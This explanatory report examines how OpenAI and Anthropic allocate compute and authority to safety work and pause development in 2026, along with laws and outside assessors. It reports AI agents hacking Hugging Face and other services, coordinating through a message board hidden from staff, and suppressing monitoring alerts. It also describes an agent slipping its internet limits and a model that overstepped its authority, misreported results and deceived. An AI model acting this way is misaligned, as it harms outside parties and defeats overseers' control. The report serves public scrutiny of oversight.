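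The lawyers asked little about resources. Under cross-examination, Campbell accepted that commercial AI products needed massive computing power of the kind Microsoft supplied, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". One of OpenAI's lawyers asked Schizer whether a lack of money kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. The nonprofit's stake in the company was by then worth an estimated $200 billion. Schizer replied that a more diligent board could have obtained even more. Both exchanges were about the total amount of resources, but a safety researcher short of chips needs to know who allocates them.

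The jury did not decide any of these questions. On May 18 it took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports, and the judge dismissed his claims for that reason. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) notes that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits. Musk announced an appeal. No court has found that Altman misled the board or that anyone broke a safety rule, so the testimony remains sworn but contested recollections from a case that a competitor brought.

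### The Hugging Face incident and the decisions that followed

In 2026 the two companies made four decisions to stop or postpone work, none of which involved an open fight.

| Announced | What stopped | For how long | Who explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 18, OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks; the largest planned run stayed on hold | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist |
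| September 25, OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Until October 1 | Sam Altman, after a company report |
| September 28, OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems |
| November 30, Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Dario Amodei, chief executive |

All four came after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had hacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models also broke into four other services. OpenAI staff later told a security conference that the AI agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving notes for one another on a message board that no employee knew about.

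The incident also alarmed OpenAI's rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave the incident and AI's growing role in building its own successors as the two reasons for slowing down, and argued that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

OpenAI had restricted one model before the public heard about the intrusion at Hugging Face. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on July 20, describes how the company paused staff access to an internal model built for long tasks because the model had failed in ways that earlier tests missed. But Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI's disclosure, so OpenAI may already have known about it when it published the post.

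### The two-week pause in August

OpenAI's explanation, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), cited the Hugging Face hack and preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Forlini reports that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that threshold, so the company may have had little choice.

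The dates suggest that the hack mattered more. OpenAI determined on August 7 that Astra might be that dangerous. If the two-week pause was over when the company announced it on August 18, as the wording implies, it must have begun by August 4, before that determination. Staff may already have suspected the result by then. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but also said the incident had underscored the urgency.

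Pachocki briefed the press, but OpenAI didn't say who ordered the pause. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group would have assessed Astra and executives would have made the decision. Altman evidently shared the concern. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that he told a newsletter writer OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". The pause is a weak test of who had authority, because there is no sign that any senior executive wanted to carry on.

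OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no sum. Outside experts estimated that investigating the hack had used $4 million to $15 million of compute, enough for about two to seven of the 1,000-chip experiments described earlier. That estimate does not include the cost of the pause. The new monitoring also adds an ongoing 20% overhead.

It is unclear how the idle chips were used. Product work and other research continued, and either could have taken them up. OpenAI disclosed that many Astra jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems, and that it was moving safety and alignment jobs first. For a researcher with an experiment on Astra, that priority could help more than a larger budget she couldn't yet use. It is also one of the few public cases in which OpenAI has put safety work ahead of other research in allocating resources.

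OpenAI also gave some staff standing authority to pause work. When monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, apparently without asking an executive first.

### September's runaway search task

Staff had a chance to use that kind of power on September 20. An agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post without using the live internet. It found a gap in the network's address system and used it to reach a public chatbot. After a successful test, it sent the chatbot 18 more questions. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

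The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether they should stop it themselves. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that they stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. If August's 30-minute rule covered this alert, they took about five times as long as it allowed. Staff could evidently stop a frontier run, but an engineer who is unsure whether to do so may well leave an expensive job running.

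OpenAI then widened the pause, stopping all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had closed the gap and attacked its own systems to look for others. It also permanently abandoned the affected model's training. In its report, OpenAI again used "we" without identifying who made these decisions. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was "adding resources" (quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*), but he gave no amount.

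This pause could also have delayed safety research. A researcher who wanted to study how one of those models behaves with tools would have had to wait, unless her work counted as part of the security testing. Stopping a dangerous activity can keep safety teams from using models they need.

Some compute did go to safety work. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI devoted a "vast amount of computing power" to AI agents that searched for weaknesses in its training systems. The agents found flaws in almost every service that gave models limited internet access. The work began after the July incident, so only part of it can have used chips freed by the September pause. OpenAI restarted training on October 1 without live internet access (Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

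### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is its best evidence that safety researchers can affect a release. On September 28 the company confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had dropped plans to launch the model in October. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, Saachi Jain said the model had become less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within its authority and reporting what it had done. The newspaper also reported that the model was more deceptive than the previous version. OpenAI attributed the decision to concerns its researchers had raised, according to CityNews' *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026).

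OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model in the September 20 incident, so no hack or escape forced its decision on this release. The timing was also inconvenient, because its annual developer conference was the next day. Altman avoided the subject in his speech there, and the company launched other products, including an upgraded version of its GPT-6 Sol model.

But the model's faults would also have annoyed customers. A business that gives an agent a long task doesn't want it to exceed its instructions and then misreport the result, so a product manager could have made the same decision as a safety researcher. OpenAI had released the earlier GPT-6 Astra that same month despite its "Critical" hacking ability, which mostly endangers people other than the buyer. A model that customers wanted and safety researchers wanted to hold back would be a much better test of who decides.

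It is also unclear how final the decision was. News reports said OpenAI had scrapped the release, but OpenAI wrote in November about holding such models back when it needed more time. The company has not disclosed how much revenue it lost or whether it moved any chips or staff to safety teams as a result. Holding back a release may free some capacity set aside to serve the model, but customers will probably use much of it for other products.

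### Anthropic's six-week delay

In August, Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Three months later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. The delay was meant to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, from theft. He said no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it. He could extend the delay if progress was too slow, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

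The decision was at least five weeks old by then. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 26 disclosed a recent decision to delay pretraining "for more than a month". The sceptical author objects that outsiders never saw the original schedule and can't check the new one, but concedes that the schedule probably did change, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The earlier date makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the delay to impress investors after its listing on November 19. September's pressures, including Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's public call for a slowdown, remain a possible cause.

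Press accounts credit the decision to Amodei or to the company, but they don't establish whether the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust or the Responsible Scaling Officer asked for it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) promised that Anthropic would stop altogether "if we ever came to believe" that AI could not be built safely, which leaves open who would have to be convinced.

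In February 2025, safety staff at Anthropic warned Amodei, the chief executive, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then nearly ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that he ordered more testing while he was closing a multibillion-dollar investment round. After nearly a week, the testers concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. The staff had enough influence to get a quick hearing, but they needed Amodei to order the delay.

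Anthropic's 2026 delay moved more staff to safety work than any of OpenAI's three decisions is known to have moved. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others were to follow, including senior team leaders. No published policy at the five companies gives a safety officer the right to take 100 people from the training teams, so the order almost certainly came from Anthropic's top leadership.

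Much of this effort may go to computer security. Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems and was building restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Protecting a model from theft is valuable, but it doesn't show whether the model hides bad behaviour. Anthropic has not published how many of the transferred employees went to alignment research, how long they will stay, or how many chips came with them.

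Anthropic also introduced a two-week wait before it uses any new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt, so safety researchers can use the company's best model before their capabilities colleagues can. That head start becomes a resource as staff rely more on Claude to run experiments. Its value will depend on how strictly Anthropic classifies projects that serve both safety and capabilities.

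Amodei called the delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Shareholders didn't appear to mind, since Anthropic's stock closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't reliably show how investors judged the essay. Still, a chief executive will find it easier to defend another delay if the share price didn't fall after the last one.

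### Six weeks of delay, two or three days of difference

The AI Futures Project, which models how quickly AI might automate its own development, estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). At least six weeks of waiting would therefore delay those capabilities by roughly one day for every 14 to 21 days waited.

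The main reason is that Anthropic's research continues while pretraining is on hold. Its researchers can spend December improving their methods and running smaller experiments, so the run that starts in January should produce a better model than a November run would have. Chips reserved for pretraining could also speed up those experiments, although Anthropic has not disclosed how it is using them. Lifland thinks the modeled delay is slightly too short.

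The same group estimates that the 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid automation, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These are medians from an uncertain model, but the comparison makes sense because the wait slows the research itself.

Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the estimate, but Amodei's essay contains a partial answer. He called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both claims can be true, since a six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead over a rival while barely changing when somebody builds a dangerous model. The delay may also be worthwhile for reasons that neither measure captures. If Anthropic uses it to make its weights much harder to steal, the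 next model will be safer even if it arrives on nearly the same date.

### Did safety staff stop the work, or did chief executives?

There is no public case from 2026 in which safety staff stopped something that a chief executive wanted to continue. Still, OpenAI's monitoring rule, the manual stop on September 20, and the researchers' role in holding back GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that safety staff can now stop work. The committee under Zico Kolter had also requested delays twice before these events.

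Another reading is that chief executives stop work when an incident or public pressure pushes them to. The August and September pauses fit this reading well, since each followed a breach. By August the companies' own employees were also applying pressure through the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which has since reached 1,386 signatures. Anthropic's delay fits less well, because Amodei denied that an incident had prompted it. But he had cited the Hugging Face hack in September as a reason to slow down, and an incident at one company can put pressure on another. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic is sometimes forced into the right decision in ways not obvious from outside.

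Incidents alone can't explain the pauses. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar cases at other companies. Meta's Muse model hacked another company during a test, and Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. Google disclosed the break-ins only in September, after a newspaper asked. Neither Meta nor Google appears to have announced a training pause in response. Their incidents may have been less serious, or their executives less worried, but the public record is too thin to tell.

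The evidence best fits the idea that authority depends on how much a stop would disrupt the company. Staff on call can halt a single run, because a mistaken halt wastes only a few hours and the company has told them to do it. Stopping all frontier training for several days, or moving 100 engineers, affects revenue and other teams. Those decisions probably need a chief executive's consent even when safety staff propose them. Holding back one model falls in between. This is an inference from a handful of decisions, and a single well-documented dispute could overturn it.

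The dates of internal requests would help establish how much influence Anthropic's safety staff have. If they asked for the pretraining delay in June, before the Hugging Face incident, and got it only in October, the incident or the pressure that followed it probably changed executives' minds. If they first asked in September and got the delay within days, they have more influence than the public record suggests. Refusals matter as much as approvals, because four approved requests would indicate much less influence if executives had turned down 40 others.

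It would also help to know what happens to someone who stops an expensive run over a false alarm. Other people will use their power to stop runs if managers thank her and fix the alarm, but the written rule will have little effect if managers give her next request for chips the lowest priority. The company may then never have to overrule anyone, because few people will try to stop a run.

Who ended the pauses matters as much as who began them. If a safety team can stop a training run but an executive can restart it, the executive decides how much time the team gets. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed who decided that training could resume on October 1, or whether any of its safety researchers wanted to wait longer.

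## Laws, minimum shares and outside assessors

A law could require executives to give safety work a certain amount of the company's computing power, and an outside assessor with the right access could check whether they do, though neither governments nor assessors can allocate the chips themselves. Most of the rules now in force deal with testing, reporting and oversight. Only the EU's code of practice lists computing power among the things safety staff should receive.

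### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act obliges companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", its term for large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter commit to "allocating appropriate resources" to the people responsible for managing these risks. The chapter lists these resources as staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. It also makes the company's management body responsible for overseeing the allocation.

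The commitment sets no number for "appropriate", so a company that refused the 1,000-chip experiment could argue that its safety staff already had enough for the models it was selling. Long-range research on future models probably falls outside the commitment. The people who test models before release have a stronger claim, because an appendix calls for adequate compute, staff and engineering support for evaluation teams. The commitment may help directors most, because a director who wants to see how the company divides its chips can point out that overseeing this is part of the job.

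The European Commission's AI Office can check compliance. Signatories send it their safety frameworks and a report on each model, and it can demand further documents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the fines are for breaking the Act, so the Office would have to show that a lack of resources led to badly managed risks. The public sees at most a summary of the documents, and the Office does not appear to have announced an inquiry into how any company divides its compute.

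OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the passage on resources, and Meta refused to sign.

### California's SB 53 and the White House Accord

SB 53, the California law behind OpenAI's second safety framework, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure it is carried out, but the law doesn't require any particular level of staffing or compute. Only the attorney general can sue over violations, and the penalty for each is at most $1 million, less than half the price of the 1,000-chip experiment.

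The law could still enforce a commitment on allocation if a company put one in its published framework, because a company that breaks its framework breaks the law. If OpenAI had put its 20% promise in such a framework, with a definition and a schedule, California could have taken it to court for missing the target. Companies therefore have a good reason to leave numbers out. The whistleblower rules would seldom help a researcher whose company refused her request for chips, because she would need reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law or was creating a specific and substantial danger. She would have a better case if the framework had promised the test she wanted to run.

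The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers all five companies. Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai signed it on September 29, 2026, along with the head of Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the two-page document describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
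3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

None of the layers sets a budget. The fourth is the most likely to lead to one, because if an auditor reported that the monitoring team lacked chips, the committee would have to make sure the team got them. How hard a committee would push depends on who appoints it, and at Meta and SpaceX the founders' votes decide who sits on the board. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

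### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and of making deceptive promises about safety. Bonta argues this makes the company a "public nuisance" under state law. The complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure that AI agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts.

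Bonta blamed the hack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The reported allegations support this claim about priorities with missing safeguards and a flawed testing environment, but they do not include a safety team being refused chips or staff. A company can test a dangerous model carelessly even if its safety teams have plenty of compute.

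California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and to give up any profits from the risky ones. Surrendered profits wouldn't go to OpenAI's safety researchers. An order to monitor models more closely would use chips, as OpenAI's new monitoring already does, but a judge is unlikely to go further and require a fixed share of compute for safety research.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He listed what OpenAI had done since July, including publishing independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI has also promised to invest "significantly more" in its ability to intervene when models misbehave, but has not given an amount.

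The documents the suit brings out may matter more than the remedy. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September and complains that the company has not answered its detailed questions. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers could ask for compute budgets and question under oath the people who approved them, which Musk's lawyers had little reason to do. OpenAI would probably fight to keep such documents sealed. The two sides could also settle first, as they did over the company's restructuring in 2025.

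### Proposals for a minimum share

A legal minimum would take part of the decision away from executives. In May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors, including Google DeepMind's Anca Dragan, called in *Science* for big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The article proposed no way to enforce the share, and none of the five companies appears to have adopted it.

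The AI Futures Project made a more detailed proposal in 2026. A company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The safety minimum would start at around 5% and rise to 25%. A company could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

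The two proposals use different denominators. The table applies both to the invented company from earlier, which has 1,000 units of compute and uses 600 of them for research. The table treats compute as the whole research budget.

| Rule | Units for safety research | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum (the company's own choice) | 36 | 6% |
| 5% of all compute | 50 | 8% |
| A third of the research budget | 200 | 33% |
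| 25% of all compute, with 70% for customers | 250 | 83% |

The last row is so high because the customers' minimum reduces the research total to 300 units. Readers who compare "a third" with "a quarter" without checking the total behind each fraction will get the order wrong.

A high minimum could waste compute. If Anthropic went from 6% of its research compute to a third, its safety teams would have to find a use for roughly $78 million of compute a week instead of $14 million, and they might not have enough researchers or good ideas. The option to donate compute would partly solve this problem, though outside nonprofits would need access to good models to use it well.

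A safety lead normally has to show that her experiment deserves chips more than somebody else's. Under a legal minimum, the head of research would need her to have enough worthwhile experiments for the company to meet its target.

### How companies could relabel their way to a target

Gan notes in reviewing earlier work that cloud providers can tell whether a job is training a model or running one. They cannot easily tell whether a training job is for safety.

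Suppose the company in the table has to reach 200 units. It already has 36 units of pure safety research and 60 of mixed work. If it counts all the mixed work and relabels 104 units of instruction-following training as "alignment", it meets the target without reassigning any chips.

The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the work instead of asking a regulator to classify it. A company that hid capability research in its safety share would pay the full cost of the compute and then have to give its competitors the results. Auditors would see the original records and decide what the company could redact. The share would start at 5%, a level deliberately set low so that companies would do little harm even if they spent all of it on capabilities.

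The proposal acknowledges that a company won't want to run safety experiments on its secret production code if it then has to publish that code, so its researchers may end up studying less realistic systems. The alternative to requiring publication is to set a minimum for unpublished research and have auditors estimate how much the company's main models would benefit from the results.

Under either version, a company could pad its safety work by rerunning an old test thousands of times and publishing every result, which would teach nobody anything and help no competitor. It could also give safety teams its slowest hardware, as researchers say OpenAI did to the Superalignment team, unless the rule counts operations instead of chips. An auditor who interviewed the safety researchers would probably catch both practices, but compute logs alone would not reveal the padding.

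A company could get around the customers' minimum by selling model access to a friendly firm, which would use the model to generate training data and sell the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data.

### Should customers or capability research pay?

Gan's model, in which extra safety compute comes from either customers or capability research, also quantifies when taking compute from each source involves less sacrifice. It assumes a regulator who wants to minimize the chance of catastrophe for a given loss of service to customers and limits how long any new capability can be delayed.

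At the start, the company gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. At full speed it takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that beats top experts at almost everything. The danger at any moment during that period is

hazard = (h + k × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the monthly risk of having a model that capable, k is the risk from each step up in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each extra 0.69 of S halves all later hazard. If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

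S grows equally fast whether the chips come from capability research or from customers. Taking them from research also delays capability progress, which gives S longer to grow but keeps the company at each risky level for longer. In the baseline, the extra knowledge outweighs the added time at risk, and a unit of compute taken from research removes 25% more hazard than a unit taken from customers.

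What the delay costs customers depends largely on the chips that become free when capability research is finished. If customers can use those chips at once, waiting is expensive for them. Gan compares how much hazard each source removes per unit of lost service:

| Source of the extra safety compute | Customers can use all the freed chips | Customers can use none of them |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 | 0.084 |
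| Capability research | 0.062 | 0.111 |

Taking chips from customers and taking them from capability research are equally good options if customers can use 63.5% of the company's compute once the research is finished. If the share is higher, it is better to take the chips from customers. If it is lower, some should also come from capability research.

In the baseline, customers can use all the freed chips, so they lose 11.5% of the service they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. The company uses most of the extra safety compute early, when the knowledge can still protect against nearly everything that follows. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% or from 25% to 14%, as mentioned earlier. H falls by about half in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 and from 0.29 to 0.15, although the first drop in probability looks much more impressive.

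These outputs depend on assumed inputs. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause at the start would cut that figure to 40%. If safety research is less productive than that, the drop would be smaller. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends when the most capable model is finished. Gan describes the result as a conditional scenario, not an estimate of the real chance of catastrophe.

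The model's choice of which activity should give up compute also changes, switching to capability research if that research uses more than 64% of compute. Gan points out that Anthropic spends at least 73% of its compute bill on things other than serving paying customers, which would make capability research the better place to take compute from. But the 73% includes safety research and everyday use of Claude by Anthropic's own staff. Without them, capability research's share could be above or below 64%.

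Gan also finds that a regulator loses little by fixing a constant share before knowing how well safety research works, unless that research also makes models more capable. Much real safety work does make models more capable, which is a problem for minimum shares. Gan assumes that the regulator can see and enforce the split, so the model doesn't apply to a company whose executives relabel projects or ignore the rule.

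### What outsiders learn from surveys

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades the companies. The panel uses public information and companies' answers to a survey. In July 2025, Anthropic got the best grade, a C+. OpenAI got a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and Meta and xAI each a D.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) includes OpenAI's answer to a question about outside testing before release. OpenAI named the US and UK government institutes for AI safety and three private evaluators, and said they had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. This helps in judging how OpenAI tests models, but it doesn't show whether the company's own testers had enough chips. The Future of Life Institute does not appear to have obtained a compute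 budget or a record of refused requests from any company for its index, and it has no power to demand either.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a company with some of the access its own researchers have. In September 2026 Altman promised such assessors "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On November 16, the day California sued, OpenAI named the first four in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

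| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment, of monitoring, is not yet settled |
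| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for alignment | Six weeks; no publishing of results on models that OpenAI hasn't released |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models as they train | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of the four has a published mandate to examine OpenAI's compute budget or the requests it refuses. Mowshowitz, on the blog thezvi, complains more broadly that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The renewed 20% promise is one of those commitments, and an assessor with access to the compute logs could settle much of the argument about it.

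An assessor might still hear about a shortage by accident, but the rules make this unlikely. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI makes the decision. If someone who isn't on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors have to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that person, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The assessors also can't read the company's Slack messages, where researchers presumably complain about chip shortages. The firings in October are unlikely to have made safety researchers more willing to speak up.

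Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI says in its defence that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It has also agreed not to withhold data just because the data is unflattering. These terms are reasonable for a first attempt at a narrow technical question but poorly suited to finding out how the company treats its staff.

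Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* contains the most promising clause, under which Transluce can request more access as it goes, OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publicly report what it requested and what OpenAI declined. The Safety and Security Committee will get the complete, unredacted findings. The public reporting will create a record of refusals, but only of an outsider's requests for access. If OpenAI's own safety teams also recorded their refused requests for chips and sent that record to the committee, its members would know far more about allocation than they appear to now.

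The assessors also depend on OpenAI for resources. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI pays for its compute and provides the devices and workspace. Time is also limited. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face hack spent six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or hard to follow.

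Goodfire's role differs from that of the other three firms. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes Goodfire's researchers helping to debug models during training, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. This may be valuable safety work, but the researchers act more as additional OpenAI staff than as outside assessors.

### Assessors inside Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further by giving six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what its own risk assessors use, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only limited categories of information, such as customers' data and some details of how its models work, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic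 encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies shared their best internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI, and then approved what METR could disclose. These terms were a big improvement on METR's earlier ones.

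METR's brief at Anthropic covers risks, incidents and safety practices but doesn't mention budgets, and METR does not appear to have published anything about refused requests there. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to make public. METR could still publish a conclusion without the numbers, for example that safety teams seldom wait longer than other teams.

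Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom or more potential for conflicts of interest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. The consulting firm Accenture will have a much wider role. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators who follow decisions about how the company builds models and verify that it keeps its safety commitments. If Anthropic committed compute to safety work, verifying that commitment would fit their role.

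Anthropic is paying for Accenture's safety evaluation, and the two companies already had a partnership to bring Claude to Accenture's clients. On the day they announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 researchers, including Hinton, published a letter arguing that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. METR takes no funding from AI companies, though critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

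Google, Meta and SpaceX signed the same accord but do not appear to have announced embedded assessors of their own.

METR's six people at Anthropic are probably better placed than any other outsiders to study how one of the five companies allocates resources. They could start with the log of compute requests, but they would learn more from interviews. The log wouldn't include an experiment that a researcher never bothered to propose, though she might mention it to someone at the next desk who doesn't work for her boss.
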